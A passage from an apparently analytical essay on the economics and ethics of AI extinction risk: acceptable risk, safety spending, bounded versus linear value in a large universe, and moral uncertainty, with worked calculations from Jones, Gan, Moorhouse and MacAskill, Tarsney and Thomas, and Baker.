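The ceiling itself may also move. Houlden reports the economist Philip Trammell's point that infinite wealth would buy a better life now than it would have a thousand years ago, because there are more things to buy. Someone with unlimited gold in the year 1000 could still have died of an infection that antibiotics now cure. If AI leads to new kinds of goods, ū might rise, and estimates based on existing goods would understate the benefit.

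A discount rate estimated from individual choices may not suit social ones. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, cite a review of experiments in which people discount the future by an average of about 33% a year, while economists who model whole economies typically use about 5%. With γ at 2, replacing Jones's 1% discount rate (before mortality) with 33% raises the acceptable risk for a singularity from 7.1% to 13.5%, and replacing it with 5% raises the risk to 10.7%. There is no obvious reason to expect estimates of γ to transfer more reliably from individual to social choices.

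### Everyone dying at once

As the first section noted, Jones's planner considers a risk of extinction as bad as each person separately facing the same risk of death, though many people think extinction is worse. Growiec and Prettner examine when it is worse. They let m be each person's yearly risk of dying individually and M the yearly risk that everyone dies together.

A selfish person who wants to live as long as possible has no reason to distinguish between the risk of individual death, m, and the risk of extinction, M. Both reduce the chance of being alive next year, so this person discounts the future by about m + M. Someone who cares about their whole family line also counts births, so they discount the future by about m + M − b, where b is the birth rate. When births exactly replace individual deaths, only M is left, because nobody is born after extinction.

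This argument shows that extinction deprives future generations of their lives, a loss that a planner with linear values for population already counts. It does not show that extinction is bad in some further way, for example because it ends human history. If it is, we should set the value of extinction below zero. Suppose that in the adoption model with γ at 2, this value is as far below zero as the value of the future without AI is above it. Then the acceptable risk for a singularity falls from 7.1% to 3.7%, or from 30.4% to 17.9% if AI also halves mortality.

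Growiec and Prettner also find that a higher extinction risk gives people less reason to reduce it. At a constant yearly risk of 0.1%, humanity can expect to last about 1,000 years, and halving the risk adds another 1,000. At 1%, humanity can expect to last only about 100 years, and halving the risk adds another 100. Someone who becomes more pessimistic may therefore spend less on safety. This effect requires the high risk to continue every year. If AI is dangerous only for a decade, the value of surviving that decade doesn't depend on how dangerous people think it is.

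### Paying to reduce the risk

In his 2025 paper on spending, Jones takes the development of AI as given and asks how much we should pay to make it safer. He assumes that there is a one-off 1% risk of extinction after ten years, that spending could remove at most half of it, and that investing a full year's GDP would remove half of that avoidable part. His representative person is selfish, has a γ of 2 and values their life at $10 million.

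In this baseline, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Jones then varies the assumptions in 10 million simulations. The best level of spending averages 8.1% of GDP, although in 33.1% of the runs it is zero because the risk is too small or too hard to reduce. As support for spending large amounts, he cites the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up almost 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%.

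The baseline result is inconsistent with the paper's other figures. With GDP per person at $85,000, spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs about $134,000 per person. This lowers each person's risk of death by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 if a life is worth $10 million. Jones seems to have measured the value of life in years of consumption but the spending in ten-year periods, which would overstate the value of safety by a factor of ten.

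If we measure both in years, a selfish person should spend nothing in the baseline case, since even the first dollar, which is the most effective, buys only about 40 cents' worth of safety. But a larger risk could justify a lot of spending. Jones cites a survey of AI researchers whose median estimate of the risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. At 5%, the corrected calculation gives optimal spending of about 8% of GDP a year. At 1%, it gives about 2% if we triple the value of survival, as Jones does to represent modest concern for future generations. So Jones could still be right that we should spend far more than we do now, a view reported by Stanford GSB (2026).

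The curvature of the utility function matters much less for how much to spend on reducing the risk than for how much risk to accept. With a 5% risk and the same value of life, the best yearly spending is about 10% of GDP if utility is linear, 9% if it is logarithmic and 8% if γ is 2. Giving up a tenth of our consumption would leave it close to its current level, so we don't need to know whether utility has a ceiling.

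### Races and speed limits

None of these models includes competition between AI developers. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) considers rivals who race to deploy AI and would all suffer equally from a catastrophe. The expected loss appears in every rival's payoff and cancels out of the condition that determines when they deploy. In this model, therefore, neither a worse catastrophe nor a stronger aversion to extinction slows the race. Satiable values could still slow it by making victory less attractive.

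*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) asks whether a regulator can limit both the risk of catastrophe from AI and the delay to its development. One rule caps the risk in any month at close to 1%. The other requires every advance in AI to arrive no more than 12 months later than it would at full speed. Whether a company can obey both rules depends on how quickly safety research reduces the risk, which nobody knows.

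Gan bases his main figures on the judgements of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. At full speed, the most advanced AI arrives after 18 months, and the risk of catastrophe along the way is 75%. Without protection, its monthly risk would be about 57 times the cap, so safety research has to halve the risk almost six times. A company that put all its computing power into safety would need about 17 of the 30 available months to do this. It would still have just enough time if safety research were only 57% as productive as Gan assumes.

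In practice the company also has to develop the AI. Gan proposes doing safety research first and then following the original development schedule. Computing power quadruples each year in his scenario, so a company that starts development a year late can keep to the schedule with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and use the rest for safety. If all the spare computing power goes into safety, the risk of catastrophe falls from 75% to 8%, even if safety research is only just productive enough for the plan to work. Customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services.

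Gan does not convert risk and services into a common measure of value, but this trade doesn't require one. The chance of survival rises from 25% to 92%, and the benefits of AI arrive at most a year late. People with linear or satiable values should all accept that delay if humanity can still reach the same future afterwards.

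## 2025: Whether a ceiling on value matters in a large universe

The economic models measure only what happens to people on Earth. In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill consider the value of the whole universe, and argue that most views with a ceiling on value judge humanity's future much as linear views do, or are just as hard to satisfy. MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, uses this to argue that improving the future is roughly as important as ensuring that humanity survives. Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of survival but would then achieve only 10% of the value it could. Raising the 10% to 12.5% would be worth as much as removing all risk of extinction. But if the survivors would achieve 90% of the value they could, removing the risk would be worth more than making the future perfect.

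### A 0.001% chance of the best future

The essay's test is a choice between a guaranteed *common-sense utopia* and a gamble with a 0.001% chance of a near-best future and extinction otherwise. In the common-sense utopia, a hundred billion people at a time live happily and freely in our solar system, with no war and very little animal suffering. A near-best future has at least 90% of the value of the *best feasible future*, which is better than 99.99% of the ways things might go.

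Humanity could in principle reach about 10²² stars, so on a linear view the best feasible future is about 10²² times as good as a utopia around one star. The gamble is then worth at least 90 quadrillion times as much as the utopia. On a view where the utopia has half the maximum value, the gamble is worth at most 1/50,000 as much as the utopia.

Moorhouse and MacAskill agree that the linear answer seems wrong, and say this is one reason to think value has a ceiling. They add that someone could rank the gamble higher and still think it wrong to take, because of the risk it imposes on other people. But they find even the ranking hard to accept.

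### Fussy and easygoing views

A *mostly-great* future is at least half as good as the best feasible one. The essay calls a view *fussy* if very few of the futures in which humanity survives would be mostly great without a serious effort to bring about the best outcomes, with 1% as a rough threshold. A view is *easygoing* if many would be. The essay defines value by gambles, so someone with a fussy view thinks a 50–50 gamble between the best feasible future and extinction is better than almost any future we are likely to get.

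| How value depends on resources | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Rises faster than linearly | Fussy | Only the very largest futures come close to the best |
| Linear | Fussy | Humanity must put most of the resources it can reach to nearly the best use |
| Rises ever more slowly, without a ceiling | Fussier than with a ceiling | Extra scale always adds value |
| Ceiling on the value of the universe | Fussy | Linear in practice |
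| High ceiling on humanity's contribution | Fussy | Linear in practice |
| Low ceiling on humanity's contribution, goods and bads counted separately | Fussy | A tiny quantity of bads is enough to spoil the future |
| Low ceiling on humanity's contribution, bads subtracted from goods first | Easygoing | Moderate scale is enough, and goods can make up for bads |

On the linear view, a future must be both vast and of high quality to come close to the best feasible value. An ideal society that filled the Milky Way would achieve only one 20-billionth of that value, because about 20 billion galaxies are within reach. Moorhouse and MacAskill also suspect that the best uses of resources produce far more value than almost all others. As partial evidence, they cite a survey in which over half of respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense.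 If value has a low ceiling, using more resources can make up for using them poorly, but this doesn't work on the linear view because the best feasible future already uses nearly all of them.

MacAskill considers the reply that extra resources might have diminishing returns even for a classical utilitarian, whose values are linear. A utilitarian might aim for the highest chance of creating infinite value and try the most promising methods first, so each further galaxy would raise that chance by less than the one before. MacAskill answers that the view would still be fussy, because the future would have to pursue something very specific. This answer is fair, but the reply matters more for gambles with extinction than for fussiness. If the first few galaxies provide most of the chance of infinite value, a utilitarian has little reason to risk them for the rest.

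### A small share of a large universe

The essay's most important argument concerns a ceiling on the value of the universe as a whole, which the authors think is the most natural kind:

1. The universe is much larger than the part we can observe, and may be infinite.
2. It therefore very probably contains a vast number of other civilisations, so humanity can change its total value by only a tiny proportion.
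3. Over a small enough change, a smooth concave function is almost a straight line.
4. So someone with this kind of ceiling should rank humanity's options almost as a linear view does.

We can include the rest of the universe in the formula for acceptable risk. Let B be the value that exists elsewhere, in units of the present human world. Extinction then leaves B, survival at the present size gives B + 1, and a successful gamble gives B + k:

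acceptable risk = [v(B + k) − v(B + 1)] / [v(B + k) − v(B)]

With the function x/(x + 0.25), the acceptable risk for a hundredfold gain is 19.8% if B is zero and 99% if B is a million. The linear function also gives 99%.

### The theorems on background populations

Similar results already existed in population ethics. In *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, first circulated in September 2020, Tarsney and Thomas study theories on which the value of a world is not a sum over its people. They ask how each theory's verdicts change given a growing *background population*, meaning the people who will exist whatever we choose.

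Their first theorem is about the average view. Suppose the background population has an average wellbeing of c. If it is large enough, the average view ranks our options in the same way as critical-level utilitarianism with c subtracted from each person's wellbeing. How large it must be depends on the options. For groups of n₁ and n₂ people whose totals after this subtraction are S₁ and S₂, with S₂ the larger, the average view prefers the second group once the background population exceeds

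(n₂ × S₁ − n₁ × S₂)/(S₂ − S₁)

For example, if nobody else exists, the average view ranks ten billion people with a wellbeing of 100 above a trillion with a wellbeing of 50. A background population of about 10.2 billion people with an average wellbeing of zero is enough to reverse this ranking.

Tarsney and Thomas prove the same limit for variable-value theories, such as Ng's number-dampened utilitarianism with a bounded weight. There is no general threshold here, because the weight can level off at any population size, however large. Several egalitarian theories similarly converge to theories that add up the value of lives but give priority to the badly off.

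One notable exception is a theory that orders people from worst off to best off and gives each person a fixed fraction of the previous person's weight. If enough people already have a wellbeing of 100, this theory ranks adding two people at 99 above adding one at 98 and one at 1,000. It never comes to rank outcomes as a sum of real numbers would, however large the background population.

To apply the theorems, Tarsney and Thomas estimate that at least 6.6 × 10¹⁷ mammals have lived since the dinosaurs died out. Weighting them by lifespan and number of brain cells reduces this to the equivalent of about 10¹³ people. They then consider ten billion present people with a wellbeing of 1, and a possible future population of 10¹⁷ people with a wellbeing of 2. They assume a 50% risk of a catastrophe that would prevent this future, and a background average wellbeing of zero. We can work out from their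 results how large a cut in the risk would justify giving up 1% of present wellbeing.

| Theory | Background population | Cut in risk worth 1% of present wellbeing |
|---|---|---|
| Average view | None | Half a percentage point |
| Average view | 10¹³ | 1 in 400,000 |
| Average view | 10²⁰ | 1 in 2 billion |
| Critical-level view | Any size | 1 in 2 billion |

The average view is normally insensitive to the size of the future, but with a large enough background population it assigns survival as much value as the critical-level view does. Extending this result to gambles requires that each option has finitely many outcomes, that we rank gambles by expected value, and that the background population is certain to be large enough.

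### How fast value approaches its ceiling

Neither the essay nor the theorems show what happens under every bounded function of total value. The calculations below independently test the essay's argument.

The exponential function v(x) = 1 − exp(−x/K) levels off on a scale set by K. If K is about 0.62, it equals 1 − 5⁻ˣ. The present world (x = 1) then has 80% of the maximum value, as it does on x/(x + 0.25), and each extra Earth closes four fifths of the remaining gap to the ceiling. Adding an amount B of value elsewhere multiplies both that gap and the difference between any two of our options by 5⁻ᴮ, so the factor cancels and the acceptable risk stays the same.

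| Value elsewhere, in present worlds | x/(x + 0.25) | 1 − 5⁻ˣ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19.8% | 20% |
| 1 | 55% | 20% |
| 10 | 90.2% | 20% |
| 1,000 | 98.9% | 20% |
| 1,000,000 | 99% | 20% |

The third step of the essay's argument holds only if the change is small compared with the scale on which the function bends. For x/(x + 0.25), this scale grows with the size of the universe, whereas for the exponential function it is always K. A hundred Earths are a tiny part of a universe that contains a million, but they are about 160 times K. If K were 10,000 Earths, the acceptable risk would be 99% both in that universe and in an otherwise empty one.

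For an unlimited prize, the highest acceptable risk is the ceiling's distance from v(B + 1) divided by its distance from v(B). As B grows, this ratio approaches 1 for x/(x + 0.25) and stays at 0.2 for the exponential function. It shrinks towards zero for functions that approach their ceiling faster than the exponential does, so a large universe makes people with those values more cautious. Someone whose values stop rising at some finite total, like Cramer's cap on money, would not care whether humanity survived once the rest of the universe had passed that total.

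This is consistent with the theorems. In their proofs, Tarsney and Thomas take the value that a group adds to the world and multiply it by a factor that depends only on the size of the background population. If the result approaches a sum over the people in the group, the theory agrees with that sum in the limit. On x/(x + 0.25), a group worth x adds

0.25x / [(B + 0.25) × (B + x + 0.25)]

As B grows, this amount multiplied by 4B² approaches x, which is the group's value on the total view. With the exponential function, the same group adds 5⁻ᴮ × (1 − 5⁻ˣ). Multiplying that by 5ᴮ gives 1 − 5⁻ˣ whatever the size of B, which is not a sum and so does not match the total view.

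This is consistent with the theorem about variable-value theories, even though the theorem covers weights that level off exponentially. Those theories also depend on average wellbeing, which new people change roughly in proportion to their number. When the background population is large, this linear effect is much greater than the exponential one. Suppose that 10¹⁵ people elsewhere have an average wellbeing of 50, and we can either have ten billion people at 100 for certain or gamble for a trillion. With exponential weights, the acceptable risk is again 99%. If the average elsewhere is 150 instead, extinction is better on these theories than adding either group.

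### The chance that the universe is almost empty

Even for a function like x/(x + 0.25), the large-universe argument depends on near certainty about what exists elsewhere. Suppose there is a one-in-a-billion chance that nothing of value exists beyond the present human world, and otherwise B is a million. The acceptable risk for the hundredfold gain is then 21.7%, compared with 99% if B were certain to be a million. Humanity's survival adds 0.8 to the value of an otherwise empty universe but only about 2.5 × 10⁻¹³ to one that already contains a million Earths, so the empty case dominates the expected-value comparison despite being so unlikely.

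So for this function, how small B might be matters more than how large it might be. Tarsney and Thomas describe the existence of other civilisations as entirely speculative, and leave uncertainty about the background population to future research. We can be sure only of the past population. About 100 billion people have lived so far, and if their lives were on average a tenth as good as present ones, B is at least 1 and the acceptable risk is at least 55%.

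Counting past animals may not raise total value further. A function of total value depends on how much wellbeing exists elsewhere, and Tarsney and Thomas think the average wellbeing of wild animals is probably close to zero, and plausibly negative. Adding a quadrillion lives with no net wellbeing would matter greatly on the average view but would not change x/(x + 0.25).

On the exponential function, uncertainty about B makes no difference either, as long as our options work equally well whatever B is. If they don't, the function is very sensitive to B. It makes saving the present world worth about 9.8 million times as much in an empty universe as in one with ten other Earths, while x/(x + 0.25) makes it worth about 370 times as much. The problem that Beckstead and Thomas raised about distant galaxies is therefore much worse for the exponential function, even though it avoids the simpler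 objection about ancient Egypt.

### Limiting only what humanity adds

A ceiling can also stay relevant in a large universe if it applies only to the difference humanity makes. If v(x) = x/(x + 0.25), where x is humanity's own contribution, the acceptable risk for a hundredfold gain stays at 19.8% regardless of what exists elsewhere. Moorhouse and MacAskill think an easygoing view needs a low ceiling of this kind.

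Their main objection is that, on such a view, the better option can be the one more likely to leave the universe in a bad state. Suppose the rest of the universe is equally likely to contain nothing or a hundred Earths' worth of value, and humanity has two plans.

| Plan | Total if the rest is empty | Total if the rest contains 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious: humanity adds 10 either way | 10 | 110 |
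| Bold: humanity adds 111 or nothing | 111 | 100 |

If we value only humanity's contribution, the cautious plan scores 0.98 and the bold one 0.50. But under the bold plan the universe is certain to contain a value of at least 100, while under the cautious plan there is an even chance that it contains only 10. The bold plan gives the universe at least as good a chance of reaching any given level of value, so preferring the cautious plan violates *stochastic dominance*. MacAskill cites work by Hilary Greaves and colleagues for a fuller discussion.

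When several civilisations hold such a view, their combined choices can guarantee a worse outcome for the universe. Suppose two of them each choose between a sure 10 units of value and an even chance of 100 or nothing, and exactly one of the two gambles would succeed. Each prefers the sure 10, so the total is 20. If both had gambled, the total would have been 100.

Tarsney and Thomas make a related objection to people who apply the average view only to the part of the universe they can still affect. Imagine two people who both do this, one of whom chooses before the other:

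1. The first person must create either one life with a wellbeing of 0, which ends before the second person chooses, or one with a wellbeing of −1, which begins afterwards.
2. The second person must create either three lives at 5 or one at 6.
3. If the first person chose the life at 0, the second ignores it as past and creates the one life at 6, because 6 is a higher average than 5. The first person counts both lives, so for them the average is 3.
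4. If the first person chose the life at −1, the second has to count it. Three lives at 5 bring the average to 3.5, while one at 6 brings it to only 2.5, so the second person creates the three.
5. The first person prefers an average of 3.5 to one of 3, and so deliberately creates the bad life.

Both would have preferred the life at 0 followed by three at 5.

An exponential function of the universe's total value avoids the objection about stochastic dominance, because it never falls when the total rises. It ranks the bold plan higher in the table above, but keeps the acceptable risk at 20% when the rest of the universe is known. So a low ceiling can stay relevant in more ways than the essay's classification allows, although this one depends on a very specific curve.

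### Counting goods and bads

So far x has stood for a quantity of good. Real futures will also contain bad things such as suffering, and Moorhouse and MacAskill distinguish two ways to account for them. In *separate* aggregation, we apply the value function to the goods and to the bads, then subtract the second result from the first. In *joint* aggregation, we subtract the bads from the goods, then apply the function to what is left. A linear function gives the same answer both ways.

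Let v(x) = x/(x + 1), and compare a future that has 10 units of good and 1 of bad with one that has 5 units of good and no bad.

| Method | 10 goods and 1 bad | 5 goods |
|---|---|---|
| Separate | 10/11 − 1/2 = 0.41 | 5/6 = 0.83 |
| Joint | 9/10 = 0.90 | 5/6 = 0.83 |

If the present world contains 1 unit of good and nothing bad, its value is 0.5 on both methods. Someone who counts jointly would accept a 44% risk of extinction for the future with 10 goods and 1 bad, but someone who counts separately would accept no risk, because they think that future is worse than the present.

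Separate counting leads to extreme concern with small amounts of bad. Suppose the maximum value is 1, a utopia around one star is worth 0.5, and another civilisation fills 10²² stars with good things, except for one star's worth of bad things. The larger civilisation's goods are worth just under 1 and its bads are worth −0.5, so it is slightly worse than the utopia. The same proportion of the world's wealth, using MacAskill's figure of $400 trillion, would be about four millionths of a cent.

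A larger prize can then make a gamble less attractive. If one star in a million is bad, a civilisation of a million stars has a value of about 0.5, while one of a billion stars has a value of about 0.001, hardly better than extinction. If the badness of suffering has no limit, the larger civilisation is far worse than extinction, as in Parfit's example of the rare disease. Goods could outweigh more bads if we raised the ceiling on goods, but MacAskill replies that the view would then become approximately linear and no longer fit our intuitions about the utopia.

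Joint counting avoids this, but it has a problem that the essay calls *scale-tipping*. Suppose a million galaxies of bads exactly cancel some larger number of galaxies of goods, so that the future is as good as extinction. If we add one utopia around one star, the future has half the maximum value. It is hard to believe that such a small change to such a vast civilisation could matter so much. But someone who thinks the ceiling on value is low could reply that one star is not a small change by their standards, since they think a whole utopia fits around it.

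The authors also argue that a floor on how bad things can get is implausible on either method. If the bads exceed the goods by 1,000 units and the floor is −1, the world's value on a joint view is −0.999. An even chance of removing the whole deficit or making it a trillion times worse has an expected value of about −0.5, so the joint view favours that gamble over leaving the world as it is. On a separate view, when the bads are already close to the floor, adding any amount of further suffering can be worth it for a few more goods.

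A view with a low ceiling on value but no floor may favour extinction. In the essay's illustration, the best future has a value of 1 and the worst −10,000. Extinction is then better than survival if the risk of the worst future is greater than about 1 in 10,000, even if survival would otherwise lead to the best future. MacAskill notes that such a view might still favour survival if aliens would settle our part of the universe if we went extinct and might do worse with it.

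This problem is severe for the exponential function, 1 − 5⁻ˣ, which gives a value of about −9.8 million to a future as bad as ten present Earths are good. A chance of roughly one in ten million that humanity produces this future therefore outweighs a near certainty of the best one. A floor on the value of the universe would not help if other civilisations are flourishing, because the total would stay well above zero and never reach the floor, however badly humanity's part went.

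## 2016 to 2026: Choosing when linear and satiable views disagree

Since nobody has settled whether value has a ceiling, a reasonable person might give some credence to both answers and still have to choose between gambles. Moorhouse and MacAskill illustrate the problem with three utilitarian views. On the first, value is linear. On another, it has a ceiling and a floor. The third has the same ceiling but no floor, so that suffering counts in full. The essay assigns these values to four outcomes:

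| Outcome | Linear | Ceiling and floor | Ceiling only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best feasible future | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Common-sense utopia | 0.0001 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Extinction | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Worst feasible future | −1 | −1 | −10,000 |

We must choose between two options. The safety-focused one has a 5% chance of the best future, a 90% chance of the common-sense utopia and a 5% chance of extinction. The upside-focused one has a 70% chance of the best future, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of the worst future.

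| View | Safety-focused option | Upside-focused option |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.0001 = 0.05 | 0.7 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.60 |
| Ceiling and floor | 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.77 | 0.7 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.60 |
| Ceiling only | 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.77 | 0.7 − 0.1 × 10,000 = about −999 |

On the linear view, the upside-focused option is twelve times as good as the safety-focused one. On the view with a ceiling and a floor, the safety-focused option is moderately better. On the view with only a ceiling, the upside-focused option is disastrous. The two views with a ceiling differ only in the value they give the worst future. If the upside-focused option had a 30% chance of extinction and no chance of the worst future, it would be worth 0.70 on every view, and the safety-focused option would be slightly better on both views with a ceiling.

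### Putting the views on one scale

A natural way to handle this doubt is to average the values, weighted by our credence in each view. But the numbers for each view only represent how it ranks gambles. If we multiply all the numbers in one column by ten, that view's ranking stays the same, but the average changes. We therefore need a common scale for comparing a unit of value on one view with a unit on another.

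The table sets extinction at 0 and the best future at 1 on every view. If we give each view a credence of one third, the common-sense utopia is worth (0.0001 + 0.8 + 0.8)/3 = 0.533. That makes it as good as a gamble with about a 53% chance of the best future and extinction otherwise, so the highest acceptable risk of extinction is about 47%. The essay gives the break-even chance as 54%, slightly higher than its table implies.

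On this scale, the safety-focused option has an average value of 0.53, and the upside-focused option has an average value of about −333. The view with only a ceiling almost entirely determines which option ranks higher, because on that view the worst future is 10,000 times as far below extinction as the best future is above it.

We could instead give each view the same difference in value between the worst future and extinction, or between the worst future and the best. We could also equalise variance by choosing a probability distribution over outcomes and rescaling the views so that their values have the same standard deviation.

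Moorhouse and MacAskill also suggest comparing the views in pairs. Suffering counts in full on both the linear view and the view with only a ceiling, so the worst future is plausibly equally bad on both. If it is worth −10,000 on each, then on the linear view the best future is worth 10,000 and the common-sense utopia is worth 1. The two views with a ceiling treat good futures the same way, so the best future is worth 1 on both.

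The next table shows each method's result for the essay's values. A positive number means the upside-focused option is better by that amount. For the variance method, the distribution has a 10% chance of the best future, a 60% chance of the common-sense utopia and a small chance of the worst future, with extinction otherwise.

| How we set the scale | Linear | Ceiling and floor | Ceiling only | Total |
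|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction to best | 0.55 | −0.17 | −1,000.1 | −999.7 |
| Worst to extinction | 0.55 | −0.17 | −0.10 | 0.28 |
| Worst to best | 0.275 | −0.085 | −0.100 | 0.090 |
| Equal variance, 1% chance of worst | 1.72 | −0.41 | −1.01 | 0.30 |
| Equal variance, 0.1% chance of worst | 1.82 | −0.44 | −3.16 | −1.78 |
| Comparison in pairs | 5,499 | −0.17 | −1,000 | 4,499 |

With the same credences and facts, the better option depends on the scale used to compare the views. Under the variance method, it also depends on the probability distribution over futures. Making the worst future rarer gives *more* weight to the view on which it is terrible, because that view's values then vary less and we have to scale them up to match the others. Moorhouse and MacAskill apply this method with their own numerical assumptions and find the two options about equally attractive, with the safety-focused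 one slightly ahead.

They reject the methods that fix the values of two extreme outcomes, because their results depend on the size of the universe. Around the 1920s, cosmologists began to realise that the part of the universe we could affect is over a billion times larger than they had thought. Someone who had fixed the value of the best future at 1 would then have had to give the linear view less than a billionth of its former weight in every choice about goods of a known size. It would be absurd for linear views to become irrelevant because the universe turned out to be bigger.

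Equalising variance can have the same fault. In the distributions above, the standard deviation on the linear view is about a third of the value of the best future, so if that value grows by a factor of a billion, the standard deviation does too. The method avoids this only if we keep the scale we had before we heard the news.

### How much credence in linear value is enough

Moorhouse and MacAskill find two approaches most plausible: equal variance and comparison in pairs. Under both, the gap between extinction and the best future is larger on the linear view than on either of the other views. They infer that when every option is better than extinction, the linear view should account for most of the difference between options.

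A simpler choice shows how strong this effect is. Suppose we can either have the common-sense utopia for certain or take a gamble that leads to either the best future or extinction. The two views with a ceiling then give the same answer, and the acceptable risk depends only on the scale and on our credence in the linear view.

| Credence in the linear view | Acceptable risk, extinction and best future fixed | Acceptable risk, comparison in pairs |
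|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 0.1% | 20.1% | 92.7% |
| 1% | 20.8% | 99.2% |
| 10% | 28% | 99.92% |
| 50% | 60% | 99.98% |

A little doubt about satiable values makes little difference on the first scale, but on the second, someone who is 99.9% sure that value has a low ceiling should still accept a 93% risk of extinction. These figures are for a best future that is 10,000 times as good as the common-sense utopia on the linear view. If it is 10²² times as good, as the essay's figure for the number of reachable stars suggests, a credence of one in 10²¹ in the linear view is enough for the same result.

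### Baker's objection to averaging

Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, treats this kind of result as a serious objection to averaging moral theories at all. He examines a rule that William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord defended in 2020, which ranks actions by their expected *choiceworthiness*. An action's choiceworthiness is the strength of the moral reasons for it according to a given theory, and the rule averages this across theories, weighted by our credence in each.

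Suppose we have a credence of 0.99999 in a moderate theory, on which the first of two actions has a choiceworthiness of 10 and the second has 5. We have a credence of 0.00001 in a more extreme theory, on which the first has 5 and the second has 1,000,000. The expected choiceworthiness of the first action is about 10 and that of the second is about 15, so under the rule we should choose the second, even though we are almost certain it is worse. This is the same problem of fanaticism as in the devil's tickets, but with an unlikely theory in place of an unlikely outcome.

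Baker points out that arguing that value has a ceiling would only help if we were certain of it, and the total view, which has no ceiling, is a serious contender. We also can't ignore high-stakes theories by claiming to know they are false, because for many of them we don't know that.

A ceiling on value within each theory would not stop one theory from dominating the calculation. MacAskill and his co-authors accept that for any theory, there is another that ranks all actions the same way but on which everything matters, say, a trillion times as much. Baker argues that we cannot rule out all of these amplified theories, because they have the same implications about cases as the original and explain them in the same way. An amplified satiable view could therefore dominate as easily as a linear one.

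A more promising repair is to place all the theories on one scale and then put a ceiling on choiceworthiness itself. Baker tries the function 100 × tanh(x/100), which is close to x for small values but never exceeds 100. The two actions now have expected values of 9.97 and 5, and the moderate theory prevails. But suppose one action is better by 100,000 on a theory with 49% credence, and the other is better by 10,000 on a theory with 51% credence. The function turns both advantages into about 100, so the second action wins even though the first action's advantage is ten times as large. Someone who takes moral uncertainty seriously should also be unsure whether such a ceiling is right, and if they average over views with and without one, the extreme theory may dominate again.

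Equalising variance prevents a theory from dominating just because its stakes are high. MacAskill and his co-authors tentatively calculate the variance over the options available in a given choice. With only two options, this makes the gap between them the same size on every theory. In Moorhouse and MacAskill's example, the safety-focused option would win by two views to one, even if the gap on the linear view were a trillion times larger. Baker's example is a person who is equally confident in Peter Singer's demanding view of our duties to the poor and in Dudeism, a tongue-in-cheek religion whose main teaching is to take it easy. It seems clear that this person should put more effort into helping others than into bowling, but the method gives both theories equal influence.

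Baker concludes that other approaches to moral uncertainty look more plausible, since they don't rely on expected values. But they have their own difficulties with the choice between safety and upside. One approach is to follow the theory we find most likely. With credences of 40% in the linear view and 30% in each of the others, we would take the upside-focused option despite being 60% confident that it is worse. Another is to imagine a *moral parliament*, in which each theory has delegates in proportion to our credence in it, and the delegates bargain over what to do. Delegates for satiable values could offer to give up resources in return for safety, as real people with these values might.

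### A small share is enough for satiable values

In work first drafted in 2016, Bostrom and colleagues ask what should happen to satiable values, which they call *resource-satiable*, if advanced AI makes the world enormously rich. If a state could give everyone in the world an excellent life with 0.1% of its income, it would matter a great deal whether it gave 0.1% or nothing, and perhaps very little whether it gave 0.1% or 10%. In a poor state, 0.1% of income would achieve almost nothing.

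The same reasoning applies to values that people hold only weakly. Bostrom and colleagues describe a planner who cares mostly about consumers' wish for cheap meat and slightly about animals. This planner allows factory farming when income is low but restricts it once income is high enough, however little they care about animals, as long as they care at all. In a very rich world, ensuring that everyone has some concern for others is therefore more important than raising the average. Bostrom and colleagues call this aim *epsilon-magnanimity*, after the Greek letter mathematicians use for a very small quantity.

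They support it by arguing that many people would prefer such a future, that generosity may require it, and that it is a sensible response to moral uncertainty. If we give a satiable value even a small chance of being correct, and can satisfy it while giving up almost nothing, a moral parliament would probably vote to do so.

The argument applies only to values that others have little reason to oppose apart from the resources needed to satisfy them. Moorhouse and MacAskill mention environmentalist views on which most of the reachable universe should remain a nature reserve forever. Setting aside one galaxy and settling the rest would not satisfy such a view.

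### Dividing a large future

Suppose a future contains a thousand times the resources of the present world, and two groups want to control them. One group has linear values. The other's values follow the function x/(x + 0.25), where x is the quantity of resources it controls. If they can't agree, they fight, and each has an even chance of getting everything. The table shows how much each group values each division, as a percentage of the most value it could get.

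| Satiable group's share | Value to the satiable group | Value to the linear group |
|---|---|---|
| Fight for everything | 50% | 50% |
| 0.1% | 80% | 99.9% |
| 1% | 97.6% | 99% |
| 1.6% | 98.4% | 98.4% |
| 10% | 99.8% | 90% |
| 50% | 99.95% | 50% |

The satiable group would accept any guaranteed share above about 0.025% rather than fight, and the linear group would accept any share above 50%, so both prefer many possible divisions to fighting. The Nash bargaining solution, a standard way to choose among them, maximises the product of the two groups' gains. Here it gives the satiable group a 1.6% share, and each group gets 98.4% of what it could possibly have. If both had linear values, these percentages would add up to 100% under every division, and neither group could do better than in a fight without the other doing worse.

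Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) describes a similar bargain on a larger scale. People with common-sense values could turn the Milky Way into their utopia, while total utilitarians settled every other galaxy within reach. The total utilitarians would lose only one galaxy in 20 billion. Groups may also differ in where they want to live or how soon they want their share, which gives them more to trade.

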